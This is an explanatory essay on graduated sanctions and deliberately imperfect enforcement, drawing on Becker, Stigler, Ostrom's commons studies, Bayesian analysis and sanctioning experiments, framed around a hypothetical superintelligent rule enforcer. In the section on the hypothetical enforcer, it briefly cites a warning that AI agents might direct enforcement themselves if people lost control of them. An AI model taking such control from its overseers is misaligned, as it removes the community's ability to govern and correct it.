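# Graduated sanctions and deliberately imperfect enforcement by a superintelligent enforcer

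## What does it mean for enforcement to be perfect or imperfect?

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start low and rise with the seriousness and number of a person's offences. Enforcement is imperfect when some violations go unprevented, unnoticed or unpunished. Nearly all human institutions enforce their rules imperfectly, mostly because they lack staff and money. An AI system far more capable than people might not face that limit. If a community gave such a system the job of enforcing its rules on a road, a fishing ground or an online forum, it would have to decide whether the system should stop or punish every violation or let some pass on purpose. Communities usually haven't had to make this choice because they lacked the means to enforce their rules perfectly.

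The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that govern shared resources well tend to punish first offences lightly. Separately, scholars of law and technology argue that a society loses something when no violation can escape enforcement.

### The stages of enforcement

Economists of law usually define enforcement narrowly. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) defines it as the use of government agents, such as police, inspectors and tax auditors, to detect and sanction people who break legal rules. A fuller account has five stages, starting with writing the rule. The second stage is prevention, which may make violations physically or technically impossible. The remaining stages are detecting the violations that still occur, judging whether each really was a violation and whether the person had an excuse, and imposing a penalty. Speeding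 shows how each stage can fall short.

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour applies equally to an experienced driver on an empty road and a novice in heavy rain, so it is too strict for the first and perhaps too lax for the second. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, the legal theorist Günther (2026) treats a perfectly written rule and perfect obedience to it as separate ideals. His example of a perfectly written rule, taken from the law scholars Casey and Niblett, is a limit of 51.2 miles per hour for one particular driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The distinction is useful because an enforcer can catch every violation of a badly written rule.

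Speed bumps are the usual way to prevent speeding. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, calls them a simple case of technoregulation, which means building rules into a technology or structure so that people cannot break them, and says that they make speeding physically impossible. That is slightly too strong because, as Günther points out, a driver who accepts damage to the car can still take the bump fast. A module inside the car that held it to the speed limit, whatever the driver did with the pedal, would come much closer to preventing speeding.

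Detection falls short because no police force can post an officer on every mile of highway. Cameras help, but the legal scholar Zittrain (2008) notes in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* that traffic-light cameras sometimes report violations that never happened, although the accused driver can contest the charge in court. Even a correct report may omit that the driver misread a sign or was taking an injured child to hospital. Both are honest errors, meaning violations by someone who accepts the rule.

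Enforcement can fail at the last stage even when all the earlier stages work. Custers reports that licence-plate recognition systems often produce so many hits that officers switch them off because they cannot follow up on every one.

Suppose, for example, that drivers in a town would speed 1,000 times in a month. Speed bumps prevent 300 of these violations, cameras record 400 of the remaining 700, and an understaffed office issues fines for 350 of those recorded. That leaves 300 violations undetected and 50 detected but not penalised. The enforcement gap, the share of would-be violations that are neither prevented nor penalised, is 35 per cent.

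### Perfect enforcement

Zittrain wrote about perfect enforcement in connection with "tethered appliances", devices such as phones and video recorders that their makers can reprogram remotely after selling them. He describes three ways whoever controls the device can control what people do with it. Preemption means designing the device in advance to prevent unwanted conduct, as with copy protection on a DVD. Specific injunction means changing the device later, in response to a ruling. In 2006 a court in Texas ordered the satellite company EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing units its customers already had, though the order was on hold pending appeal when Zittrain wrote. Surveillance means sending information about the device's use to the maker, and through the maker to the authorities.

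The main division in Stanford CIS's (2010) summary of Zittrain's chapter is between changes to the built environment that make detection and punishment more likely, such as traffic-light cameras, and changes that make the wrongful act harder or impossible, such as speed bumps. Either could in principle close the enforcement gap. But a driver photographed speeding can still explain why to a court, while a driver whose car cannot exceed the limit has no offence to explain and gets no hearing. For this reason, Zittrain thinks the objection that enforcement locks in mistakes applies less to surveillance than to the other methods, since surveillance can start a case without deciding it.

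The more recent *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) is about detection and penalty. Kolt argues that enforcement today is partial because people and the organisations they run have limited attention and administrative capacity. AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little or no human supervision, could operate fast and widely enough to discover and penalise even the most minor infractions. Kolt expects this would probably worsen people's relationship with law, partly because they could no longer resist unjust laws.

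Together, these accounts define enforcement as perfect when the enforcer prevents each violation or detects and penalises it, so that the enforcement gap is zero. This definition doesn't cover how the enforcer treats the innocent. A police force that fined every driver would leave no speeding unpunished. Similarly, the economist Stigler (1974) argues in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that real agencies could easily catch most guilty people if nothing limited how many innocent people they charged and convicted. Enforcement can therefore be perfect even if the rules are bad or some penalties are wrongful.

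### Automated enforcement today, and the hypothetical enforcer

No superintelligent enforcer exists. Present systems automate single stages, or short runs of them. Kolt reports that AI is used mostly in the writing and judgment stages. A Brazilian city used it to draft a law in 2023, the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft regulations with it, and some American federal judges have used it for legal research and drafting opinions. He discusses enforcement in the narrow sense as a future use, in which AI agents could, if authorised, watch street cameras, detect traffic violations and issue citations. Günther describes cameras as an everyday presence in public and private places, and discusses individually calculated speed limits that AI would make possible.

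Speed cameras, an older and simpler technology, are the nearest thing to a complete automated chain of enforcement. According to Custers, many countries go from a camera's signal to a printed fine with little or no human involvement. These systems cover only one kind of offence, and only where a camera is installed.

The superintelligent enforcer is thus a thought experiment. We assume that it detects nearly every violation, at very little cost per case. It can prevent a violation or respond afterwards, with anything from a reminder to exclusion from the community. It judges facts better than people do, but can still make mistakes. People still write the rules, so a rule may be mistaken or out of date. We also assume that the system follows the community's instructions about how strictly to enforce, because otherwise the community would have no decision to make. This assumption is generous.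 Kolt warns that companies or governments in control of AI agents could use enforcement for their own ends, and that the agents might direct it themselves if people lost control of them.

### The argument from cost

The standard economic account of why societies tolerate violations comes from Gary Becker and George Stigler. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats the offender as an ordinary decision-maker. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. Let Y be the gain from the offence in money, p the probability of conviction and f the penalty in money. The expected utility of the offence is then

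p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U stands for how much the person values a given sum. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to Y − pf. If obeying the rule brings no gain of its own, the penalty deters that person when

p × f > Y

that is, when the probability of detection and conviction times the penalty exceeds the gain.

Stigler gives the example of a $1,000 fine and a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which make an expected penalty of $100. If speeding is worth $60 to a commuter who is late for work, the commuter will slow down. A courier with a valuable delivery who gains $150 from speeding will keep doing it. To deter the courier, the authorities can raise the fine above $1,500 or the chance of conviction above 15 per cent. An enforcer that caught every speeder would need a fine of only slightly more than $150.

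Detection and penalty are interchangeable in this way only for people who are indifferent to risk. In Becker's model, people who like risk respond more to a rise in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty, and the reverse is true of people who dislike risk. He cites two studies of seven serious crimes, using data from American states, in which the probability usually had the larger effect. Those studies date from the 1960s and rely on correlations across states, so they support but do not prove the idea that certainty matters more than severity.

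Why, then, would a society not simply catch everyone? Becker agrees that if deterrence were the only aim, the authorities could push the probability of conviction close to 1, set penalties above the gain from offending, and cut offences almost at will. His objection is the bill. He asks how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished, and answers by adding up the losses:

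L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

Here O is the number of offences, D is the net damage they do (the harm to others minus the gain to offenders), and C is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the social cost of punishment, with b close to zero for fines, which only transfer money, and above 1 for imprisonment, which burdens the public as well as the prisoner. Raising p reduces offences but increases C. In 1965 American governments spent more than $3 billion on police and courts, and spending on seven major felonies averaged about $500 per reported offence. At some point the next conviction costs more than the harm it prevents. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, summarises the result as an optimal amount of crime, which minimises society's total loss.

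Under the same formula, if offenders are indifferent to risk, halving the probability of conviction and doubling the fine leaves deterrence unchanged and reduces spending on police. Repeating this step leads to very rare convictions with enormous fines, which is close to the opposite of the pattern Ostrom found. Stigler gives a reason to stop well before that point. A thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal five thousand, so penalties have to rise in steps to discourage the worse offence as well as the lesser one.

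Stigler gives "one decisive reason" why a society must forgo complete enforcement, which is that enforcement is costly. A superintelligent enforcer would remove most of that reason. If C in Becker's formula falls to nearly zero and all penalties are fines, so that b is nearly zero too, only D(O) remains. Because D subtracts the offender's gain from the harm, the best outcome may still include some violations, such as speeding to hospital when the trip is worth more to the driver than the risk it imposes on others. But the enforcer would detect each of these violations and charge a fine equal to the harm, and the calculation gives no reason to leave any undetected. Stigler would allow even fewer exceptions, since he doubts that a society places any positive value on what an offender gains from murder or arson.

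Enforcement still has drawbacks when detection is inexpensive. Stigler lists the expenses of innocent people who have to defend themselves, the loss of public confidence when courts convict them, and the burden that an agency places on those it regulates. These are good reasons to make enforcement accurate and unobtrusive, but weaker reasons to overlook people who are plainly guilty. Anyone who wants a superintelligent enforcer to deliberately enforce rules imperfectly will need reasons other than the expense of enforcing them fully.

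Cheap enforcement also changes the effect of rules, even if their wording stays the same. Zittrain observes that where cost has limited how far a legal doctrine extends in practice, its reach can grow as the cost falls. Lawmakers who set a speed limit expecting police to stop one speeding driver in a thousand chose a certain level of strictness. If every speeding driver pays the same fine, the limit becomes a thousand times stricter without a vote.

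### Lenient penalties and missed violations

In the deterrence inequality, leniency means a low penalty, f, while missed violations mean a low probability of detection, p. People often confuse the two because both seem to go easy on offenders. A town that catches every speeder and charges $100 imposes the same expected penalty as a town that catches one in ten and charges $1,000. But every speeder in the first town learns that someone noticed, while nine in ten in the second hear nothing. The enforcement gap is therefore zero in the first town, despite its much lower fine, and 90 per cent in the second.

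Some cases are close to the line between perfect and imperfect enforcement. An officer who sees a speeding car and waves it on leaves a gap in enforcement by using discretion, the authority to overlook a violation or choose a lighter response. There is no gap if the officer records a formal warning that will count against the driver next time, because that warning is the lowest step of a graduated sanction.

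Ostrom's evidence concerns light penalties under close monitoring, while the legal argument against perfect enforcement mostly concerns violations that nobody detects or prevents. The success of light penalties is therefore not evidence that communities benefit from missing violations, and it may even depend on missing few. Stigler argues that a heavy penalty is unnecessary for a first offence because it may be almost accidental and the person is unlikely to repeat it. To apply this reasoning, an enforcer must detect offences reliably enough to know which are first offences.

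## What did Ostrom find about punishing first offences lightly?

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes farmers, herders and foresters who watched one another closely, so they were well placed to tell a first offence from a repeated one. They shared common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and canals, which many people use and can ruin by overuse. Ostrom looked for communities that had kept such a resource productive without state control or division among private owners. Many scholars and policy advisers at the time believed that users would ruin the resource unless one of these was in place.

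Ostrom worked mostly from other scholars' field studies and archival research. Her long-lived cases were the alpine meadows of Törbel in Switzerland, the mountain commons of three Japanese villages, the irrigation canals around four towns in eastern Spain, and a federation of irrigation associations in the Philippines. In 1435, 84 irrigators near Valencia approved written rules for their canals, and the villagers of Törbel formally set up their association in 1483. Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, so on their own they can't show how failed communities punished offenders.

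### The principle

The rules differed greatly from place to place, so Ostrom looked for broader conditions that the communities shared and that might explain why people kept obeying. She listed eight of these as "design principles". Under the fifth, graduated sanctions, users who break a rule are likely to receive a penalty from other users or from officials who answer to them, and the penalty depends on the "seriousness and context of the offense". Under the fourth, monitoring, the people who check on the resource and its users are either users themselves or accountable to the users. Ostrom called the list speculative and declined to claim that its principles were necessary for success.

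Ostrom expects users to raise the penalty for someone who keeps breaking the rules. She says this in her explanation of the fifth principle, whose wording doesn't mention previous offences.

Ostrom found the first penalties in these communities surprisingly low, but her fullest evidence for this comes from Spain and Japan. In the Philippine federation, members owed an average of about 39 days of unpaid work on the canals in 1980 and missed a little over two of them. The associations fined absentees, and only one had serious trouble collecting the money. Some by-laws also allowed an association to expel a member and confiscate the land. In Törbel, a regulation of 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Ostrom describes the fines for breaking it as substantial and reports no graduated penalties there.

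### The fine books of Castellón

Rain is scarce and irregular around Valencia, and a farmer who stole water at the right moment could save a crop. When water was low, as it usually was, farmers along a canal took it in a fixed order from head to tail. Each could take as much as their crops needed, as long as they wasted none. Anyone who wasn't ready had to wait for the next round.

This arrangement made cheating easy to see. The next farmer in line usually waited near the canal to open his own gate, and would notice if the farmer before him took water past the end of his turn. Paid guards called ditch-riders patrolled the canals. An elected official, the syndic, supervised the guards and could lose his post if he handled the water unfairly. Farmers could challenge any of them before a water court that met every Thursday outside Valencia's cathedral.

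The best figures come from Castellón, a very similarly organised irrigation district where the books of fines for 1443 and 1486 have survived. Ostrom takes them from the historian Thomas Glick. There were 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, or more than one a day. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers started the rest. About 42 per cent of the cases involved attempts to get water illegally, such as by taking it by force or interfering with the canal. The rest, more than half, involved harm to other people, such as flooding a road or wasting water, which Ostrom attributes to error or negligence.

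Two-thirds of the offenders appear only once in the year's book. Of the rest, 41 per cent were involved in two cases and 12 per cent in more than five. One irrigator in 1486 accused others of theft five times and faced the same accusation 13 times. Ten of those 18 incidents were between members of two families.

The authorised fines were high, but people actually paid a few pennies at most, even though the syndic kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser kept the other third, so both gained from larger fines. Glick found that the amount varied with the gravity of the offence, general economic conditions and probably the offender's ability to pay, but he doesn't list previous offences as a factor. The Castellón books are therefore good evidence that fines were low and rose with seriousness, but weaker evidence that they rose with repetition. Glick also told Ostrom that serious cases went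 higher, with anyone who cheated on a large scale or defied a ditch-rider ending up in the king's court.

Ostrom used the books to estimate how often irrigators obeyed. Castellón had about 1,000 hearths in the fifteenth century, and she treats each as one irrigator. If a full rotation took about two weeks, each irrigator had about 25 chances a year to take water illegally. The books record about 200 illegal takings a year, so the calculation is

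1,000 × 25 = 25,000 chances

200 ÷ 25,000 = 0.008

On this estimate, irrigators took water illegally on fewer than one in a hundred occasions. Ostrom assumes that the guards missed some thefts, but says that compliance would still be remarkable if the rate were two, three or even four times as high. At four times the rate, there would be 800 thefts a year (a rate of 0.032), and irrigators would obey the rules about 97 per cent of the time.

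The count of chances is a weaker part of the estimate than the count of thefts. A farmer whose fields are wet after a storm has no reason to steal, so many of the 25,000 chances may have involved no temptation. If water was worth stealing in only five of the 25 rotations, there would be 5,000 real chances and the recorded rate would be 4 per cent. With four times as many thefts, it would be 16 per cent. Most irrigators would still be obeying most of the time, but the result would be less impressive.

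Multiplying the thefts by four implies that the guards caught only one theft in four. The enforcement gap among thefts would then be 75 per cent, even though compliance stayed high. The books can't show how many thefts went undetected, since they list only the people who were caught. Ostrom instead bases her case for close monitoring on the patrols, the neighbour at the next gate and the large number of fines. She estimates that about a third of the irrigators would have had an encounter with a guard in a year.

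Such small fines can hardly have kept people honest by themselves. By the deterrence inequality, a few pennies would not outweigh the value of a crop in a dry week, even for a farmer who was certain to be caught. Glick accepts this and thinks the low fines had a purpose. In his view, the system tolerated small-scale cheating, which made a rigid rotation more flexible by letting a farmer who badly needed water take it and pay. In such cases the fine worked much like a price, which leaves the question of why so few farmers chose to pay it.

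Later historians have disputed parts of the background. In *Las huertas valencianas*, Peris-Albentosa (2015) compared the accounts of Glick, Ostrom and the political scientist Arthur Maass with research on Valencian irrigation published since the 1980s. He agrees that local users ran their canals with considerable autonomy, but finds that the evidence from the thirteenth to the eighteenth centuries doesn't support the picture of peasant communities with democratic and extremely stable institutions across the region. His findings don't change the count of fines, but they weaken Ostrom's inference that the similarity between 1443 and 1486 shows the system was stable. The guards may also have answered to a narrower group of people than her fourth principle suggests.

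### The ladder in the Japanese villages

Ostrom's account of Japan follows the political scientist Margaret McKean, who described the villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka in a chapter of *Making the Commons Work* (Bromley, Feeny and colleagues, 1992). For centuries, villagers there gathered timber, thatch, animal fodder and plants for fertiliser from common land on the mountainside. The villages closed much of this land for most of the year. The village headman announced a "mountain-opening day" when people could start harvesting a particular plant.

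Closing the land made violations obvious, because anyone on it before opening day was breaking the rules. Most villages hired young men as "detectives", who patrolled the commons every day on horseback in pairs. In some places this was among the most prestigious jobs a young man could have. In others all the eligible men took turns, and one village had no detectives but let anyone report an offence.

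The written codes set out penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence and took account of the offender's past behaviour. They also depended on how readily the person made amends. The steps were roughly these:

- For a minor violation, the detective demanded some cash or sake, usually one bottle, which he and his colleagues were free to drink.
- The village kept whatever the offender had cut and seized the person's tools and horses. The offender had to pay the village a fine to get the tools and horses back.
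- The village could shut a persistent or defiant offender out of the commons and eventually out of all dealings with other villagers.
- The last step was banishment.

Villagers very rarely faced penalties near the top of the scale. Across the three villages, McKean found one case that ended in ostracism. It began when a man cut grass on a day when the village had forbidden everyone to work. The commons were open and the cutting did them no harm, so an apology would have settled the matter. But the man was a village elder and former headman, and he argued in effect that the rules did not apply to him. He refused to apologise and turned away relatives who tried to mediate. The village raised the penalty in stages until he had to do all his trading in distant towns, and finally it withdrew its help with fires and funerals. McKean regards his claim to be above the rules as a more serious threat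 to the village than the offence.

The lightest penalty did not stop every violation, and nobody seems to have expected it to. In the weeks before opening day, impatient households entered the closed land so often that the detectives collected more sake from them than they could drink and gave the surplus away. McKean reports that some detectives also ignored offences in exchange for sexual favours. To guard against such abuses, villages had detectives patrol together and held groups of households responsible for their members, so a detective who broke the rules risked being exposed by colleagues who did not want to share the blame.

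McKean thinks the graduated penalties worked because people who broke a rule out of desperation knew that the village might forgive them once, while people who did so out of malice knew that they would eventually suffer for it. She cautions that loyal villagers have reasons to present their history favourably. The villages were also small and close-knit, and their members depended on one another, which would have helped even badly designed rules to work. Collective responsibility made the rules easier to enforce, but it also meant that villages could punish people who had done nothing wrong.

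### Thirty intruders in Hirano

A former detective in Hirano, by then a respected elder, told McKean about a patrol on which he came upon thirty intruders in a closed part of the commons. They included the heads of some of the village's leading households. They had gone in before opening day to cut a type of pole that villagers used to make trellises for vegetables on their private plots. They believed that the headman had mistakenly set opening day too late, and that without the poles they might lose the entire vegetable crop.

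The detectives could not settle this with a bottle of sake because the intruders outnumbered and outranked them. The detectives instead reported it up the village hierarchy to the top. The village penalised all thirty, but ordered them to donate to the village school instead of giving the usual sake.

McKean interprets this kind of group entry as civil disobedience, a protest against the headman's error and not disrespect for the rules that protected the commons. Some of the intruders were people everyone in the village would have recognised. The penalty upheld the rule without treating them as thieves, and the money went to something that benefited the whole village. McKean doesn't say whether the headman changed the date or admitted a mistake, so the episode is evidence that a village could withstand a protest, but not that the protest led to the rule being corrected.

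The detectives found the intruders and the village penalised them, so there was no enforcement gap in this case. The villagers were able to protest because they could physically enter the closed land and could easily bear the penalty.

### Why a light penalty may be enough

Ostrom explains the low penalties with an idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who wrote about why people pay taxes. Levi calls their behaviour "quasi-voluntary compliance" because most people pay when nobody is directly forcing them, but the state can coerce those it catches not paying. In Levi's theory, people go along with a rule when they believe that it achieves its purpose and that others are obeying it too. The second belief matters because nobody wants to pay while everyone else cheats.

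Penalties therefore not only deter people who might cheat but also reassure people who are willing to obey as long as others do. Levi usually has a government in mind as the enforcer, but Ostrom's communities had no outside authority enforcing their rules from day to day, so the users had to provide this reassurance themselves.

When a guard catches an irrigator taking water out of turn, Ostrom expects that the theft will stop, the irrigator will pay a fine and lose some reputation, and the irrigator will learn that someone else who tried the same thing would probably be caught. Ostrom thinks this last result makes the offender more confident that others are obeying the rules. A small fine is enough to teach this. Other people will also hear about the incident, and the offender's good name will depend on following the rules from then on.

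Someone who usually obeys the rules but took water to save a dying crop may resent a large fine and become less willing to cooperate. The person imposing the fine may also have reason to be lenient, since next year's emergency could be their own. Ostrom therefore describes a conditional commitment among users, in which each promises to follow the rules except in a dire emergency, provided the others do the same. She adds that people who make honest mistakes need some way to make up for them, or they may come to see the rules as unfair.

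This account differs from the models of cooperation that game theorists were using at the time. In many of them, everyone cooperates until one person cheats, and then everyone stops for good. Ostrom had seen nothing like this in her cases. Users tolerated a certain number of violations and went on obeying the rules, and the number they tolerated varied with the circumstances. She thought the real danger came from people who broke the rules repeatedly, because others might copy them. That is her reason for raising the penalty when a small one has failed.

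In Ostrom's view, monitoring was also useful when it found no theft. A farmer who watched the canal and saw none learned that others were obeying and that it was safe to keep obeying too. Watching took little extra effort, because farmers had to be near the canal for their turn anyway.

Most of this reasoning depends on detection. If guards caught one thief in a hundred, a thief fined a few pennies would learn mainly that he had been unlucky, and honest farmers would have little basis for trusting their neighbours. The point about resentment holds however rarely guards catch anyone, since a harsh fine could still embitter an honest person, but it is a reason only to keep penalties low, not to let violations go undetected. Ostrom also adds the condition that the people imposing the penalties know a great deal about one another's circumstances, which would be hard to meet in a large or anonymous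 community.

Her explanation fits the cases well, but she developed it from those same cases. They combined low penalties with close monitoring, locally made rules and easy ways to settle disputes. To find out how much the low penalties contributed, researchers would have to compare them with fixed or heavier ones under otherwise similar conditions.

### When neighbours said nothing

One episode does look like deliberate non-enforcement. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in Yamanaka broke the rules of the commons, and nearly everyone knew it. People crept in at night, cut trees above the permitted size and used forbidden tools. Inspectors and other witnesses kept quiet, partly out of sympathy and partly because they were confident the trouble would pass before it did lasting harm. The commons survived, and McKean reports that villagers tried to restrain themselves and stole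 only out of desperation.

This enforcement gap came from discretion, and the witnesses knew enough about what was happening to judge how much damage their neighbours were doing. McKean also points to two safety margins. Yamanaka could use a larger commons that it shared with other communities on the Kitafuji slope, and McKean suspects that the village's rules were stricter than the forest required.

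Villagers were much stricter where one violation could do serious harm. During a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, both farmers and guards were strongly tempted to break the dikes and take water, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over. Yamanaka also became stricter when its safety margin shrank. In 1939, after the Kitafuji slope had become less productive, it turned its own commons into a closed reserve, so that anyone found there would plainly be breaking the rules.

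## Do graduated penalties work better than fixed ones?

A guard who catches someone for the first time usually can't tell whether the person is an honest member who slipped or a cheat who will do it again. A fixed penalty treats the two alike, while a graduated one delays the harsh response until the person's conduct has revealed more about them. The delay is worthwhile only if a second offence reveals much more than the first. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much more it reveals.

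### What a second offence reveals

Suppose that 95 per cent of a community's members are cooperative but break a rule by mistake on 5 per cent of occasions, while the other 5 per cent cheat every time. In a community of 1,000, about 47.5 cooperative members and all 50 cheats will break the rule on any one occasion. The probability that a violation is an honest error is therefore

(0.95 × 0.05) ÷ (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.0475 ÷ 0.0975 ≈ 49%

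If the same person breaks the rule again on the next occasion, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely, the probability that the person is cooperative becomes

(0.95 × 0.05²) ÷ (0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05) = 0.002375 ÷ 0.052375 ≈ 4.5%

The guard can do no better than chance at judging whether someone is a cheat after one violation, but can be fairly confident of it after two.

In this community, a heavy penalty for every first violation would fall on about 47 honest people as well as the 50 cheats. If the community saved the heavy penalty for a second violation in a row, it would fall on two or three honest people and still reach every cheat. The drawback is that each cheat could commit one violation without the heavy penalty. That may be acceptable if the violation is cutting an armful of grass too early, but not if it is breaking a dike in a drought.

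The result depends heavily on how many cheats there are. The table gives the probability that an offender is cooperative, assuming the same 5 per cent rate of mistakes.

| Share of cheats | After one violation | After two in a row | After three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 20% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 49% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 31% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 1.0% | 0.05% |

If only one member in a hundred cheats, a fifth of those who offend twice in a row are honest, so the community has reason to wait for a third offence before imposing a severe penalty. But if one member in five cheats, five out of six first offenders are cheaters, and a mild first penalty mostly benefits them. A community therefore needs some idea of how common cheating is before deciding how many steps its penalties should have.

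The words "in a row" matter too. With a 5 per cent error rate and 25 chances a year to break a rule, roughly the number Ostrom assumed for Castellón, an irrigator would make at least two mistakes in 36 per cent of years. An enforcer that counted offences and never forgot them would push many honest people up the scale simply because they had been members for a long time. It could instead let old offences lapse or compare them with the number of times the person obeyed.

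Mistakes may also come in clusters, because someone who has misread a rule will probably break it again in the same way. If a cooperative member who errs once has an even chance of erring the next time, the probability that a double offender is cooperative is 32 per cent rather than 4.5 per cent. A warning that explains the rule can reduce this problem, because a repeat offence by someone who knows what the rule requires is better evidence of bad faith.

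Waiting for a second recorded violation before imposing a heavy penalty allows more cheating when guards miss violations. If guards notice every violation, someone who always cheats is caught a second time on the second violation. If they notice one in ten, that person will commit 20 violations on average before guards record a second, and will receive a light penalty or none for the first 19. This is another reason light first penalties go well with close monitoring.

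False accusations cause a different problem, because they make repeated accusations weaker evidence that someone is uncooperative. Suppose the guards also wrongly accuse cooperative members on 5 per cent of the occasions when those members obey. The probability that someone accused twice in a row is cooperative then rises from 4.5 to about 15 per cent. *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024) summarises a similar result from a theoretical model that Iwasa and Lee published in 2013. In that model, graduated sanctions work best when reports of people's actions are rarely wrong and people differ in how sensitive they are to differences in payoff. The second condition also makes sense in the Bayesian example, because if all members were alike, a first offence would not help the guards distinguish between them.

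Bayes' rule describes only what an enforcer can learn from offences, not how a small first penalty changes people's behaviour. By the deterrence inequality, a driver who gains $150 from speeding will obey if a $200 fine is certain, but may speed once if the first fine is $20. The driver may still obey to keep a clean record, because the next offence would bring a larger fine and they might need to speed in a real emergency. Someone who is leaving town for good doesn't have this reason to obey. The net effect has to be measured by experiment.

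### Experiments with people

The most direct test is a laboratory experiment by van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*. Participants shared a simulated resource and could sanction one another for taking too much. The researchers compared graduated sanctioning, in which the severity of the punishment depended on the offender's history of breaking the rule, with strict sanctioning, which made no allowance for a good record. They also varied whether the type of sanction was imposed on a group or chosen by its members.

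In the experimental game, graduated sanctions did better than strict ones in the long term. The results only partly supported letting the group choose its own type of sanction. It is plausible that the advantage of graduated sanctions took time to appear, because players can't learn much from one another's records early in the game. Since the experimenters set the conditions, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than any of Ostrom's case studies. But the game was simplified, and players did not risk losing a crop or have to live beside the people they punished.

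Comparing graduated sanctions with strict ones also does not rule out that a low fixed penalty would work just as well. *Institutions influence preferences* (2008) offers some support for this possibility. It fitted a mathematical model to data from an experiment in which an outside authority enforced the rules of a shared resource. Low fines deterred people surprisingly well. When participants voted against having a fine at all, cooperation first increased and then gradually declined. In the model, it increased because people adopted a social norm as their own, and declined because participants responded to violations, accidental or not, with violations of their own. Low fines kept cooperation stable by stopping this cycle.

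This is close to Ostrom's explanation of why small penalties reassure people who are willing to cooperate. But that explanation doesn't require the fine to increase for repeat offenders. The increase may be needed only for people whom a small fine doesn't deter, and a group with very few of them might do about as well without it. To measure what the increase adds, researchers would need to compare a rising penalty with a fixed one that costs offenders the same on average.

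How groups come to use penalties well is a separate matter, which DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from regulatory failure*, studied with 288 undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest. The students managed a simulated resource for real money. The researchers gave the groups one of three starting experiences:

- no enforcement, in which members could neither talk nor punish one another
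- lax enforcement, in which they could do both
- "regulatory abuse", in which they could punish one another but not talk.

Half the groups then received guidance based on restorative justice, which aims to repair relationships as well as enforce the rule. A facilitator encouraged them to discuss whether and why to use sanctions. According to DeCaro and colleagues, the principles of restorative justice include hearing both sides, giving warnings first and penalising only those who persist.

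Groups that began with no enforcement or lax enforcement soon reached moderate cooperation through voluntary agreements. Because these agreements worked fairly well, the groups never discovered how sanctions could have improved their results. After experiencing abuse, groups with guidance learned to restrain themselves and coordinate their sanctions, and they cooperated better, while groups without guidance held on to their early misconceptions and either gave up on enforcement or built cruder systems.

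The experiment did not compare graduated with fixed penalties, so it can't show which work better. The guidance also combined discussion, explanation and restraint, any of which could have produced the improvement. But the same power to punish made cooperation worse in some groups and better in others, which suggests that copying a successful community's schedule of penalties may achieve little if the members don't understand the purpose of the mild first step.

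### A simulated search for the best penalties

Experimenters usually compare a few penalties that they have chosen in advance. Zosh and colleagues instead had a computer search for the best ones. In their game, four players each take between 0 and 5 units from a shared resource. Each player's payoff is

h − 0.8a − 0.05a²

where h is the player's own harvest and a is the average harvest of all four. If everyone takes 2 units, each earns 0.2, which is the best the group can do. A player who takes 3 while the others take 2 earns about 0.95. The temptation to take more is therefore worth about 0.75, and if all four give in to it completely, they take 5 units each and end up with a loss of 0.25.

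In theory, fines of 0.75, 1.49 and 2.22 for taking 3, 4 and 5 units would just cancel the gain from each excess. These fines start low and rise with the seriousness of the offence, but they fail the stricter test for graduated sanctions used by Zosh and colleagues, which also requires each increase to be larger than the last. Here the increases get slightly smaller.

The simulated players learned by trying different harvests and remembering the average result of each. In some versions they also assumed that similar harvests have similar consequences, so a fine for taking 3 units made them a little warier of taking 2 or 4. A simulated planner tried many schedules, with fines of up to 10, and kept the one that left the players best off overall. In another version, two political parties proposed schedules and the players voted. The last column shows how much each schedule recovered of the welfare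 lost through selfish overuse.

| Who set the fines, and for whom | Fine for taking 3 | Fine for taking 4 | Fine for taking 5 | Welfare recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, applied to learning players | 0.75 | 1.49 | 2.22 | 15.2% |
| Planner, players who ignore similarity | 0.92 | 2.13 | 2.42 | 91.3% |
| Planner, players who use similarity | 0.99 | 1.70 | 10 | 91.5% |
| Planner, same players, fines shared out among them | 0.80 | 10 | 9.99 | – |
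| Elected party, players who use similarity | 2.92 | 1.75 | 5.53 | 81.1% |

The theoretical fines did badly because they gave people who were still experimenting too little reason to stop. When the players used similarity, the planner settled on small fines for small excesses and a very large fine for the largest. These fines nearly passed the stricter test, but the increase from 3 to 4 units was slightly smaller than the increase from 2 to 3.

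When the players got the money back, fines cost the community nothing overall, as in Becker's formula. The planner then had no reason to keep them low, and it set the fines for taking 4 and 5 units at or near the maximum. The fine for taking 3 stayed low because a heavy one would have deterred players from the acceptable harvest of 2, which is so similar. When the players ignored similarity, the fine for taking 3 also rose to nearly 10.

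A light penalty for a small excess lets people use everything the rule allows without keeping a safe distance from the limit. This argument for leniency differs from the Bayesian one, and it holds even when the enforcer knows exactly who did what. In the simulation, the fine followed automatically from the harvest, so there was no enforcement gap, and the search still produced a light penalty for the smallest offence.

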